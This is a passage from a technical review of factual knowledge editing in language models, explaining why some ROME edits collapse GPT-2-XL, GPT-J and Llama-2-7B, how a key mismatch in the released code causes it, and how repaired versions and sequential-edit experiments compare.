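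It is less clear whether the harm comes from editing facts or from fine-tuning in general. With the aggressive LoRA, 100 edits with shuffled targets reduced the spread as much as 100 proper ones, so Anand treats that result as a side effect of fine-tuning. The list of Qwen runs has no shuffled version of the mild LoRA, so its effect could also be a side effect of fine-tuning. The mild LoRA's effect also appeared on Mistral, but its size varied more than threefold with the order of the edits.

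The loss carried over to a more realistic test, in which the model answered freely after a search system had supplied three documents. The test was deliberately harsh, as every question came with one correct document, one outdated one and one designed to mislead. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the mild LoRA, 45.4% with MEMIT and 2.9% with AlphaEdit, which confirms that the AlphaEdit model's damage went beyond multiple-choice questions. The measure correctly ranked the edited models by how badly they would do, but it was much less reliable for individual answers. With the mild LoRA, it predicted which facts would go wrong better than the unedited model's confidence did, but with MEMIT it was hardly better than chance.

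## Which single edits break a model, and how often

Gupta and colleagues came across disabling edits in January 2024, while testing how many edits one model could take. They drew four random series of 1,000 CounterFact facts and used ROME to apply each series, one fact at a time, to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. Nearly every edit succeeded until some point between about the 100th and the 1,000th, when the model suddenly lost most of the facts edited earlier and its task scores dropped to zero. After one such failure, GPT-J completed a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show* by repeating "CBS" dozens of times.

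The same edits also broke fresh copies of the model and moved their weights about as far as they had in the series, so accumulated damage from earlier edits was not the cause.

In February, Yang and colleagues reached the same result with single edits. They used ROME to make each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J, then measured the model's perplexity. A small number of edits raised it to extremely high levels. The 30 edited models with the highest perplexity scored markedly lower than the original on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA.

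A third group published the same finding that month. In *WilKE*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied 1,024 edits in a row and saw the weights of the edited layer jump at particular facts. The weights jumped at the same facts when they changed the order of the edits or made each of those edits alone. To list these facts, they used ROME to reverse each edit by restoring the original answer. They looked for facts that ROME inserted easily but reversed less than 10% of the time, then picked out by hand those with an abnormal jump in the weights.

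### How many edits, and how much damage

Yang and colleagues repeated their scan on GPT-2-XL and Llama-2-7B, counting a model as collapsed if its perplexity passed 1,000. The table shows how many ROME edits collapsed each model and the scores of each model's worst-damaged copy.

| Model | Disabling edits among 21,919 facts | Rate | Perplexity before and after | PIQA (%, chance is 50) | LAMBADA (%, chance is 0) |
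|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 77 | 0.35% | 68.39 → 179,837.93 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 44.6 → 0 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 0.39% | 50.34 → 184,391.46 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 61.4 → 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 0.10% | 37.25 → 7,751.07 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

The damage to Llama-2-7B looks much milder in perplexity, but its task scores are just as close to chance.

The counts for the two GPT models probably don't depend much on the threshold. In a follow-up study that June, Yang and colleagues edited the models with 1,000 random facts from the rest of CounterFact, and perplexity never rose above 74 in GPT-2-XL or 51 in GPT-J. Among the disabling edits whose subject opens the prompt, the lowest perplexity was 2,178 in GPT-2-XL and 5,095 in GPT-J. A threshold of 500 or 2,000 would therefore have given roughly the same counts, unless some facts outside the random 1,000 produce perplexities between these two groups.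 The peak values are less stable, with GPT-2-XL's highest perplexity at 179,838 in the first study and 26,085 in one run of the second.

Altogether, the three models broke on 107 different facts, which Yang and colleagues collected in a set called HardCF. The follow-up found that none of Llama-2-7B's 21 facts breaks either GPT model. The other 86 facts caused 77 collapses in GPT-2-XL and 85 in GPT-J, so 76 of them must break both. A fact that breaks one of these two models nearly always breaks the other, even though the models differ fourfold in size and came from different developers.

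As recently as 2026, *One Mask to Rule Them All*, a study of how to detect and reverse edits, reported that ROME edits to GPT-2-XL can raise perplexity to anywhere from the hundreds to the tens of millions.

### ZsRE and the other editing methods

The scan also covered ZsRE, and it included MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning on both datasets. Yang and colleagues report single-edit collapses only for ROME on CounterFact. ROME edits to GPT-J with ZsRE's 10,000 test records showed nothing unusual, probably because the subject usually comes late in ZsRE's questions, while nearly all the facts that break GPT-J begin with their subject. A ZsRE test without collapses is therefore weak evidence that edits written as statements are safe.

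Yang and colleagues tested a fifth method, KN (Knowledge Neurons), separately on the first 1,000 CounterFact facts. KN searches for the individual neurons associated with a fact and rewrites their output weights. Yang and colleagues report that KN frequently caused collapse in all three models, but they give no count. KN also edits poorly, with an edit success of only 28.7% on GPT-2-XL in the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues.

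MEMIT broke no model with a single edit, but it can break one when it applies the HardCF facts in sequence. When Yang and colleagues used it to apply all 107 to Llama-2-7B, perplexity reached about 68,500, compared with 99.8 after 107 ordinary facts. Hu and colleagues argue that MEMIT partly hides the problem by spreading each change over several layers. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND each did about as much damage to Llama-2-7B with ordinary facts as with the HardCF facts, so the particular difficulty of the HardCF facts seems specific to ROME and its relative MEMIT.

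### Subjects to screen for

In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, almost every disabling edit has a subject that is a single token at the start of the prompt. Examples from HardCF include "France is a part of the", "Nintendo is based in" and "Xbox is a product of". The new answer does not seem to matter much, since the list includes both absurd answers (Xbox as a product of Dodge) and plausible ones (Minecraft as a creation of IBM). The only exceptions Yang and colleagues mention are a few GPT-J cases with subjects like "Jackson Jackson".

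*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, illustrates the pattern with three ROME edits. One made "China is located on the continent of" end in "Antarctica", and perplexity rose fiftyfold. The other two did no such harm. "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" begins with its subject, but the edit was harmless because the subject is longer than one token. In "The capital of Germany is", the subject comes late. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence by themselves, but Hu and colleagues found that editing "Germany is a part of the continent of", where the subject comes first, causes an abnormal jump in both GPT models, so the position of the subject matters as well as the subject itself.

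Hu and colleagues' list for GPT-2-XL includes two facts that don't fit the pattern of a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. "Thorleif Haug is a citizen of" has a subject of more than one token, and "The official language of Kalajoki is" has its subject near the end. If Yang and colleagues mention every exception among their 77 cases, neither fact is one of those cases. Hu and colleagues selected facts by failed reversals and weight changes, not by perplexity, so these two edits may have distorted the weights without breaking the model.

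Screening for the pattern catches nearly all the known cases but also flags many harmless edits. Yang and colleagues built a harder test set, HardEdit, by having GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false facts that each begin with a common one-word subject. With ROME, 469 of these edits (34%) broke GPT-2-XL. Some of the others may not have fit the pattern exactly, because one word can be several tokens. Screening should therefore count tokens in the prompt as the model receives it. In GPT-2's tokenizer, a word's token count can depend on whether a space comes before it.

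Llama-2-7B breaks on different facts. The subjects of its 21 cases end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", "Joe Garagiola Sr." and "Bandai Co., Ltd." Yang and colleagues did not work out why. When they applied the same edits to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, perplexity never rose by more than about two points, so the weakness seems specific to Llama-2.

Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B do not collapse when edited with the facts that break the GPT models, because their tokenizers put a special start marker before the text, so the subject is no longer the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, all three models collapsed. If the original ROME code is used with a tokenizer that adds no marker, or in a pipeline that strips it, it is worth screening for one-token subjects, as with GPT-J.

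### The odds of a disabling edit in a series

If each edit has a probability $p$ of being a disabling one, a series of $n$ edits contains at least one with probability

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n .$$

For GPT-2-XL, the probability that a single edit causes collapse is $p = 77/21{,}919 \approx 0.0035$. The probability of at least one collapse in a series of 100 edits is then $1 - 0.9965^{100}$, or about 30%. A 95% chance of seeing a collapse requires $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p) \approx 850$ single edits.

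| Model | At least one in 100 edits | At least one in 1,000 edits | Edits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 30% | 97% | about 850 |
| GPT-J | 32% | 98% | about 770 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 62% | about 3,100 |

These figures assume that the editor uses the original ROME code, draws facts at random from CounterFact, and edits a model that responds to each new edit as an unedited copy would. The last assumption has some support, since the facts that broke Gupta and colleagues' models late in a series of edits also broke unedited models. But it ignores gradual degradation, which could eventually allow other edits to break the model too, so the true risk may be higher for a long series.

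The least realistic assumption is that facts are chosen at random. Many CounterFact subjects are obscure people and places with names several tokens long, while real updates often concern companies, countries and products with short, common names. If one edit in ten fits the pattern and about a third of those break the model, as with the GPT-3.5 facts, then $p$ is about 3.4%, and 100 edits have a 97% chance of including at least one that breaks the model. Someone whose prompts never begin with the subject should see far fewer collapses than the table predicts.

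The calculation fits fairly well with the failures that Gupta and colleagues saw between about 100 and 1,000 edits. It predicts that half of all series will meet a disabling edit within the first 200, so a failure near the 100th edit is unremarkable. It also predicts that about 3% of series will get through 1,000 edits without one, which gives roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of the four series tested would last that long. The researchers never edited the same subject twice in a series, which may have lowered the risk slightly, because subjects such as Spain and Xbox appear in more than one disabling fact. They tested two models, but both received the same four series and break on almost the same facts, so the results are closer to four observations than to eight.

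The later study by Gupta and colleagues used 5,000 facts in its sequential runs, and every run collapsed with the original code. About 19 of those facts should disable GPT-J, so a run without a collapse would have been very unlikely.

### Why earlier tests missed the effect

Some tests covered too few edits to reliably include one that breaks the model. Fifteen volunteers compared text from edited models for the ROME paper, and they might well have noticed a model that could only repeat one word. But the comparison covered just 50 facts, which gives about a one in six chance of including a disabling edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also uses a small sample, evaluating ROME edits to GPT-J on 100 CounterFact facts. With the original code, a random sample of that size would contain no disabling edit about two times in three. If $n$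 random edits cause no collapse, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 100 edits that is 3%, roughly eight times the actual rate for GPT-J.

The main ROME results looked normal even though the samples were large enough that they should have included disabling edits. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 CounterFact facts on GPT-2-XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. At the rates in HardCF, these samples should have contained about 26 and 8 disabling edits, and the chance that the smaller sample contained none is below one in a thousand. The broken copies were almost certainly there, but too few to move the average neighbourhood score by more than its reported margin of error.

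Disabling edits were even harder to spot from the edit success rate, because they usually count as successes. When Gupta and colleagues used the original code to apply 5,000 single edits, each to a fresh copy of GPT-J, 99.92% succeeded. Only four failed, although a typical sample of this size would contain about 19 disabling edits.

Average perplexity would have exposed the problem, because perplexity has no upper limit. In Yang and colleagues' follow-up, the edits that disabled GPT-J produced a mean perplexity of about 28,800. Eight such edits among 2,000 would have raised the average from about 50 to more than 160.

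Choosing facts deliberately also takes far less work than drawing them at random. If a third of the facts that fit the pattern break GPT-2-XL when edited, testing eight of them gives the same 95% chance of seeing a collapse as testing 850 random ones.

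## Why some ROME edits change the weights too much, and the repairs

Nearly all the edits that break GPT-2-XL and GPT-J have a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. They break the models because the last step of ROME's released code divides by a number that should be positive for every fact but is close to zero for some of these subjects. The change to the weights is then hundreds of times too large. Two groups traced the problem independently in 2024. Gupta and colleagues described the error in *Rebuilding ROME* in March. *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their June study, also explained why the error is harmless for most subjects.

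### The intended formula and the released code

ROME has to send the subject's key $k$ to the new value $v_*$ while disturbing the layer's other keys as little as possible. Meng and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising a quantity subject to an exact condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{\top},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Because $C$ is symmetric, multiplying both sides by $C^{-1}$ turns this into $\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. The condition $\hat W k = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the update matrix is

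$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

The vector $v_* - Wk$ is the residual, the difference between the value the edit should produce and the one the layer produces now. The row vector $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$ determines how strongly the edit acts on each input. The denominator, a single number, scales the update so that the layer's output for input $k$ changes by exactly the residual.

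This denominator equals $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which is positive for every nonzero $k$. For any vector $x$, $x^{\top}Cx$ is the sum of the squared dot products of $x$ with the old keys, so it can't be negative. If $C$ is also invertible, then both $C$ and $C^{-1}$ are positive definite.

The released code computed something slightly different:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k_u}.$$

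Here $k$ is the prefixed key, which Meng and colleagues averaged over 20 random texts placed before the subject, half of them five tokens long and half ten tokens long. The unprefixed key $k_u$ comes from the prompt alone, including any words before the subject, so in "The capital of Germany is", the key for "Germany" does not come from the first token. The code used $k_u$ instead of $k$ in the residual and in the second factor of the denominator.

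The mixed denominator $k^{\top}C^{-1}k_u$ compares two different vectors, and nothing keeps it positive. Suppose we rescale the space of keys by $C^{-1/2}$, which shrinks the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two keys in the rescaled space. Then

$$k^{\top}C^{-1}k_u = \|C^{-1/2}k\|\,\|C^{-1/2}k_u\|\cos\theta .$$

If the two keys point in nearly the same direction, the code's update is close to the intended one. The denominator is zero if the keys are perpendicular and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

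The angle also determines how much unnecessary damage the code does. Its update still sends $k_u$ to $v_*$, but the least damaging update that does so would use $k_u$ throughout. Compared with that update, the code's update adds $1/\cos^2\theta$ times as much squared error on old associations, measured by $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top})$. At 30 degrees this is a third more damage than necessary, which would probably go unnoticed, but at 89 degrees it is about 3,300 times as much.

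### A two-dimensional example

Let $C$ be the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $k_u = (0.01, 1)$, so the two keys are almost perpendicular. Write $r = v_* - Wk_u$ for the code's residual. The intended denominator is $k^{\top}k = 1$, but the code's is $k^{\top}k_u = 0.01$. Its update is therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{r\,(1,\;0)}{0.01} = 100\,r\,(1,\;0),$$

which shifts the output for an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ by $100\,x_1 r$.

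The edited prompt's key, $k_u$, has a first entry of 0.01, so its output moves by $100 \times 0.01 \times r = r$, from $Wk_u$ to exactly $v_*$. The output for an input equal to $k$ moves by $100r$, a hundred times the residual, and the output for an input with a first entry of 0.5 moves by $50r$. Only inputs whose first entry is zero keep the same output.

An edit can therefore succeed and still ruin the model. The standard test of edit success uses the prompt without a prefix, so the edited layer receives $k_u$ and returns $v_*$. This holds for any pair of keys, provided the denominator isn't exactly zero, because multiplying $\Delta_{\text{code}}$ by $k_u$ puts the same small number in the numerator and denominator. The prefixed key $k$, however, is an average of the subject's keys in the middle of running text. Many tokens in ordinary text have keys that partly resemble $k$, and the edit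 shifts the layer's outputs for those tokens by large multiples of $r$. All these shifts lie along $r$, the vector meant to push the model towards the new answer, which may be why a broken model so often repeats a single word.

### The measured sizes

Yang and colleagues measured the numerator and denominator of the update separately to see which was responsible. They compared the facts that break each model with 1,000 other CounterFact facts. The table gives the average norm of the numerator and the average absolute value of the denominator.

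| Part of the update | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator, disabling edits | 168.55 | 140.27 | 4.57 |
| Numerator, ordinary edits | 79.91 | 88.69 | 16.52 |
| Denominator, disabling edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |

In GPT-J, the numerator is 1.6 times as large for disabling edits as for ordinary ones, while the denominator is about 320 times smaller. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives an update of roughly 3,500 for disabling edits and 7 for ordinary ones, a ratio of about 500. This ratio is rough, because dividing averages differs from averaging the result for each edit, and 0.04 has one significant digit. But it is close to the ratio of about 400 that Gupta and colleagues found when they measured the weight changes directly. In Llama-2-7B, the numerator is smaller for disabling edits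 than for ordinary ones, so the larger updates are due entirely to the denominator.

The denominator contains $C$ and the two keys but not $v_*$, so it doesn't depend on the new answer. This is consistent with the known disabling edits, which include both plausible and absurd answers. An editor can therefore compute the denominator before searching for $v_*$ and stop if it is abnormally small. Normal values differ between models, so this check needs some ordinary edits for comparison. The cosine of $\theta$ would be easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the scale of the keys.

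Yang and colleagues then tested the cause by replacing $k_u$ with $k$ throughout the code, changing nothing else, and repeating the edits. They call this version C-ROME, for Consistent-ROME.

| Highest perplexity after one disabling edit | Unedited | Released code | C-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

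Since only the keys changed, this is strong evidence that these collapses require the mismatch. The mismatch also seems to do slight harm in ordinary edits. Among those made to Llama-2-7B, the highest perplexity was 36.7 with the released code and 33.6 with C-ROME.

MEMIT's formula has no denominator that can approach zero. For a single new fact with residual $r$, its update for one layer simplifies to

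$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^{\top}}{1 + k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k},$$

and the denominator is never less than 1, even if the residual comes from a different key. Hu and colleagues attributed MEMIT's resistance partly to spreading the change over several layers, but the formula alone would go a long way towards explaining why no single MEMIT edit broke a model.

### Why the key of a first token is unusual

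In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token receives no information from other tokens at any layer. In "France is a part of the", $k_u$ therefore comes from a token with no context. When ROME computes the prefixed key, "France" follows five or ten other tokens, and attention mixes their information into its vector. If the subject is longer than one token or comes later in the prompt, both keys come from tokens with some context, and they are usually similar.

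Yang and colleagues first looked for this difference in GPT-2-XL with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a plane and tries to keep similar ones close together. The unprefixed keys from disabling edits clustered apart from the prefixed keys of the same subjects. The first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same unusual distribution, although most of those prompts are harmless to edit. When the researchers put random text before the prompts that cause collapse, the subjects' keys clustered with those of ordinary subjects. The unusual keys therefore come from the token's position, not the fact being edited. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plots show that the groups separate but not by how much.

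Stronger evidence is that Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B also collapsed under the edits that disabled the GPT models when Yang and colleagues removed the start marker. These edits raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to between 16,280 and 206,308, and the worst one raised Llama-3-8B's above three million. Removing the marker does little harm by itself. When the subject was the second token, Llama-2-7B's perplexity stayed at about 33 after ordinary edits without the marker.

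If first tokens are unusual because they lack context, the effect should disappear in a model where the first token can attend to later ones, such as the encoder of Google's T5-3B. Yang and colleagues plotted six layers of that encoder and saw no clear separation in any of them between the first tokens of the prompts that cause collapse and 77 later tokens from ordinary prompts. This supports the explanation, but not very strongly, because T5 also differs from GPT models in its training and in how it represents position. The comparison also relied on looking at plots, and Yang and colleagues did not edit T5.

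#### Position embeddings

A first token also differs from later ones in its position embedding, which encodes the token's place in the input. Yang and colleagues tested whether this difference matters with two swaps. In prompts that cause collapse, they gave the first token the position embedding of the second. In ordinary prompts whose subject is the second token, they gave the subject the position embedding of the first. They again ran Llama-2-7B without its start marker.

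| Average perplexity after a ROME edit | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first, normal position | 19,878 | 28,835 | 67,437 |
| Subject first, given second position | 1,398 | 26,978 | 72,693 |
| Subject second, normal position | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.3 |
| Subject second, given first position | 39,715 | 48.7 | 2,105 |

They conclude that position embeddings play a role but are not the only cause. That role may depend on how each model represents position. GPT-2-XL adds a position vector to each token's initial vector, so the swap changes everything computed from that token. GPT-J and Llama-2 use rotary position embeddings, which affect only how strongly tokens attend to one another. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself full weight at any position. Assigning it the second position therefore could not have changed its key, $k_u$, in either model.

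The swap's failure in GPT-J and Llama-2 is therefore unsurprising and suggests that lack of context is enough to make a first token's key unusual. In GPT-2-XL, position clearly adds to the problem. The swap cut average perplexity by a factor of 14, but even the least damaged model still had a perplexity of 1,008.

Giving a second token the first position had uneven effects. Perplexity ranged from 81 to about 912,000 in GPT-2-XL and from 33 to about 42,000 in Llama-2-7B, so a few extreme cases could account for much of the averages. GPT-J never collapsed in this test.

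Rotary embeddings may also explain GPT-J's few exceptions to the one-token pattern, such as "Jackson Jackson". If a subject at the start of a prompt consisted of two identical tokens, the second would attend only to itself and the first, so in GPT-J both would have exactly the same key. The two tokens of "Jackson Jackson" probably differ slightly, because only one follows a space, so this explanation is a guess.

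The explanation doesn't predict which one-token subjects will cause collapse. About a third of the GPT-3.5-written facts that begin with a common one-word subject broke GPT-2-XL when edited. The denominator becomes tiny only when a key is nearly perpendicular to the prefixed key, and not every unusual key is. Keys in these models have thousands of entries, and unrelated vectors with that many entries are often close to perpendicular, but how close varies by subject.

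### The full-stop cases in Llama-2

Even with the start marker, 21 edits disable Llama-2-7B, and their subjects all end in a full stop. The denominator for these edits is tiny, and C-ROME prevents the collapse, so the key mismatch is involved here too. It remains unexplained why the two keys differ when the subject isn't at the start of the input.

Research on "massive activations", a few values inside a model that are far larger than the rest, may offer a lead. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7B they occur at the starting token and at the first delimiter, such as a full stop. When a start marker is added before the text, the first word no longer has massive activations, but the first full stop still does. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that adding the marker to Llama-2-7B did not change where they occur.

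In a prompt that begins with "Joe Garagiola Sr.", the subject's last token is the first full stop. In the prefixed versions, another full stop probably comes before it, because every example prefix that Gupta and colleagues list ends in one. Massive activations could therefore affect $k_u$ but not $k$, if they have appeared by the layer that ROME edits. "Bandai Co., Ltd." fits this idea less well, because the name contains an earlier full stop.

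Putting a sentence that ends in a full stop before the prompt should make these edits harmless, even with the released code. Llama-2-13B should also withstand them, since *House of Cards* found massive activations in that model only at the starting token. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions, but it would be easy to do.

### Using one key throughout

The repair is to use the same key everywhere in the formula. Gupta and colleagues' r-ROME uses the prefixed key, as Meng and colleagues had intended, and makes the same correction as C-ROME. Their p-ROME uses the unprefixed key. Both have a positive denominator for every fact, but they assign the new value to different keys. The table applies each version to the two-dimensional example, with $r = v_* - Wk_u$ as before and $r' = v_* - Wk$.

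| Version | Denominator | Shift for the edited prompt, $k_u$ | Shift for an input equal to $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 0.01 | $r$ | $100\,r$ |
| r-ROME and C-ROME | 1 | $0.01\,r'$ | $r'$ |
| p-ROME | 1.0001 | $r$ | about $0.01\,r$ |

An r-ROME edit works when the subject appears in running text but has little effect when the subject opens the prompt. A p-ROME edit does the reverse. For most facts, though, the two keys are similar, so both versions should work in both settings.

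Gupta and colleagues tested all three versions on the same 5,000 CounterFact facts. They made each edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J, then applied all 5,000 in sequence to one copy. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

| GPT-J, 5,000 facts (%) | Edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate edits, released code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
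| Separate edits, r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| Separate edits, p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| Sequential edits, released code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| Sequential edits, r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| Sequential edits, p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

The sequential results are the most important test of the repair, because about 19 of the 5,000 facts should cause disabling edits. With the released code, the model collapsed and lost most of the edited facts. With r-ROME, the weight changes were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly, and the model did not suddenly collapse. Its general ability still declined gradually, which is a separate problem with long series of edits.

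The neighbourhood scores are much less encouraging, given that chance on these prompts is about 50%. After 5,000 edits, r-ROME scored 59.52% and p-ROME scored 52.57%, hardly better than the collapsed model's 52.05%. However, the p-ROME model had not collapsed. In GPT-J, p-ROME preserved GLUE scores better than r-ROME towards the end of the series. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because random prefixes make r-ROME's updates noisier. In GPT-2-XL, r-ROME preserved the scores better.

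For separate edits, r-ROME's neighbourhood score on GPT-J is almost five points higher than the released code's. Removing the disabling edits cannot explain this, because 19 edits in 5,000 would change the average by less than half a point. The improvement may not be entirely real, because the released code's 75.8% on GPT-J is identical to Gupta and colleagues' figure for GPT-2-XL and about three points below what Meng and colleagues measured on GPT-J in 2022. On GPT-2-XL, r-ROME improved the score by only 0.6 points.

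p-ROME generalizes less well to paraphrases. In GPT-2-XL, it carried the new answer over to 88.67% of them, compared with 95.75% for r-ROME and 96.38% for the released code. This would be expected if p-ROME's edits depend more on the exact context of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues may have tried this repair in 2022 without recognizing it. While choosing how to sample the prefixes, they tested a version with none and rejected it because the overall score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Without prefixes, $k$ and $k_u$ are the same vector, so this version should have had no disabling edits. The average score did not reflect this benefit, which was much more important than the three points lost.

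### Where the repaired edit fails to take

C-ROME prevents collapse on the hard cases, but mostly by leaving the model's answer to the edited prompt unchanged. Yang and colleagues measured an edit success of 5.19% (4 of 77 edits) on the facts that break GPT-2-XL, compared with 96.16% on ordinary facts. Most of the hard edits fail because C-ROME writes the new value for the prefixed key, while the test prompt starts with the subject and so produces the unprefixed key. In the example above, the output for the unprefixed key moves by only a hundredth of the residual.

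At test time, they therefore started these prompts with a prefix chosen at random from the texts that ROME had used to compute the key, so that the subject was no longer the first token.

| C-ROME on each model's hard cases (%) | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success, no prefix at test | 5.19 | 30.59 | 18.65 |
| Edit success, prefix at test | 100 | 100 | 91.27 |
| Generalisation, no prefix at test | 14.29 | 30.77 | 12.70 |
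| Generalisation, prefix at test | 16.88 | 32.94 | 29.37 |
| Generalisation on ordinary facts | 41.88 | 50.00 | 46.73 |

The prefix restores edit success almost completely, which confirms that the edit is in the weights but the bare prompt doesn't trigger it. Generalisation improves much less and remains well below its level on ordinary facts. The same repair reached over 95% on GPT-2-XL in *Rebuilding ROME*, so Yang and colleagues evidently scored paraphrases more strictly than Gupta and colleagues did, and only the differences within this table are informative.

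The workaround makes the edit depend partly on software outside the model. That software has to store the prefixes, recognise every prompt that begins with an edited subject, and add a prefix to it. The extra tokens take little compute, but they are unrelated to the prompt and can affect the answer. Anyone who downloads the edited weights and types "France is a part of the" without a prefix will probably get the old answer. Adding a prefix to every prompt removes the need to recognise edited subjects, but it puts irrelevant text in every user's prompts.

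Models with a start marker or chat template don't need these repairs for one-token subjects. The problem mainly affects models like GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, and Llama-2-7B when the subject ends in a full stop.

For these models, p-ROME looks like the obvious alternative because it sends the bare prompt's key exactly to the new value, but neither group reports its results on the hard cases separately. If all first tokens have nearly the same key, an edit written for "France" as a first token would also shift the output for the first token of almost any other text. Yang and colleagues found that, in the layer of GPT-2-XL that ROME edits, the keys of first tokens lie on average 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens, and GPT-J shows the same concentration. The estimate of $C$ offers little protection against this shift, since first tokens are rare in the Wikipedia sample.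 Any resulting harm did not disable GPT-J, which went through 5,000 sequential p-ROME edits without a sudden collapse.

In July 2026, *KnowledgeDebugger* reproduced both the fault and the repair on GPT-2-XL, using a fact that was not in the earlier studies. This was the edit that places China in Antarctica and raises perplexity fiftyfold. The denominator and the norm of the update are both around 10 for a normal edit to this model, but each was off by three orders of magnitude for this one. With r-ROME, all the measures returned to their normal ranges. They show that the damage was gone, but not whether GPT-2-XL still completed the bare prompt with "Antarctica". C-ROME's results on similar facts suggest that it may not have.

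*KnowledgeDebugger* reproduced the collapse using the ordinary ROME option in EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, so that option evidently still had the mismatch in 2026. Anyone editing with EasyEdit should therefore select r-ROME, which the library also includes, and then check that the model gives the new answer when the subject is the first word of the prompt.

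## How a long series of edits breaks a model

r-ROME, which uses one key throughout ROME's formula, avoids the disabling edits, but GPT-J still slowly loses general ability over thousands of edits in a row. Other editors cause similar gradual damage, and some eventually make the model collapse.

### Gradual loss, then sudden loss

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues ran four series of 1,000 CounterFact edits, which show how the failure develops. While nearly all of ROME's new edits to GPT-2-XL and GPT-J still succeeded, the neighbourhood score was already falling, and the models were losing facts that ROME had inserted earlier. Every fact in a series had a different subject, so the edits were changing unrelated facts. Scores on the GLUE tasks often declined as well. Then a single edit caused the collapse, and the GLUE scores fell to zero. These are F1 scores, which can reach zero when a model stops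 giving usable answers, whereas guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task would score about 50%.

Constrained fine-tuning caused only the gradual loss. New edits kept succeeding, but GPT-J lost the old ones so quickly that it retained only a handful at a time. MEND had hardly any gradual phase. The model lost earlier edits almost immediately, and its GLUE scores fell to zero within 100 edits.

With ROME, accumulated edits caused a slow decline, and then a disabling edit caused a sudden collapse. The distance between the edited weights and the original ones rose in steps, and each step coincided with a jump in the number of forgotten facts.

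MEMIT's sudden loss needs another explanation, because the edit at which the model broke did no such harm when applied first. The timing also points to accumulated damage. ROME broke the models anywhere from about the 100th edit to the 1,000th, as expected if each edit carried a small, independent risk. MEMIT broke them at a more predictable point, before 1,500 edits in GPT-J and at around 4,000 in GPT-2-XL, which looks more like a limit on the total damage a model can take.

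Until that point, MEMIT did less damage than ROME. The models lost about a third as many inserted facts, and GPT-J's GLUE scores held steady, although some new edits failed. GPT-J therefore went from nearly normal to broken even though no single edit was responsible, so an abrupt failure does not prove that the last edit was a disabling edit.

### Ordinary and hard facts in series

Yang and colleagues separated the two causes by running two series of 107 edits. One series used the 107 disabling facts in HardCF, and the other used facts drawn at random from the rest of CounterFact. The table shows Llama-2-7B after each series.

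| Method | Perplexity, ordinary facts | Perplexity, hard facts | PIQA, ordinary facts (%) | PIQA, hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 37.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion | 78.0 | 54.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 | 70.7 | 52.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 | 51.6 | 52.9 |

All four methods collapsed the model when the edits were hard facts. With ordinary facts, fine-tuning and MEND still collapsed it after only about a hundred edits, so for these two methods the accumulation of edits is enough. ROME left the model almost intact, and the model's LAMBADA score fell only from 68.1% to 67.3%.

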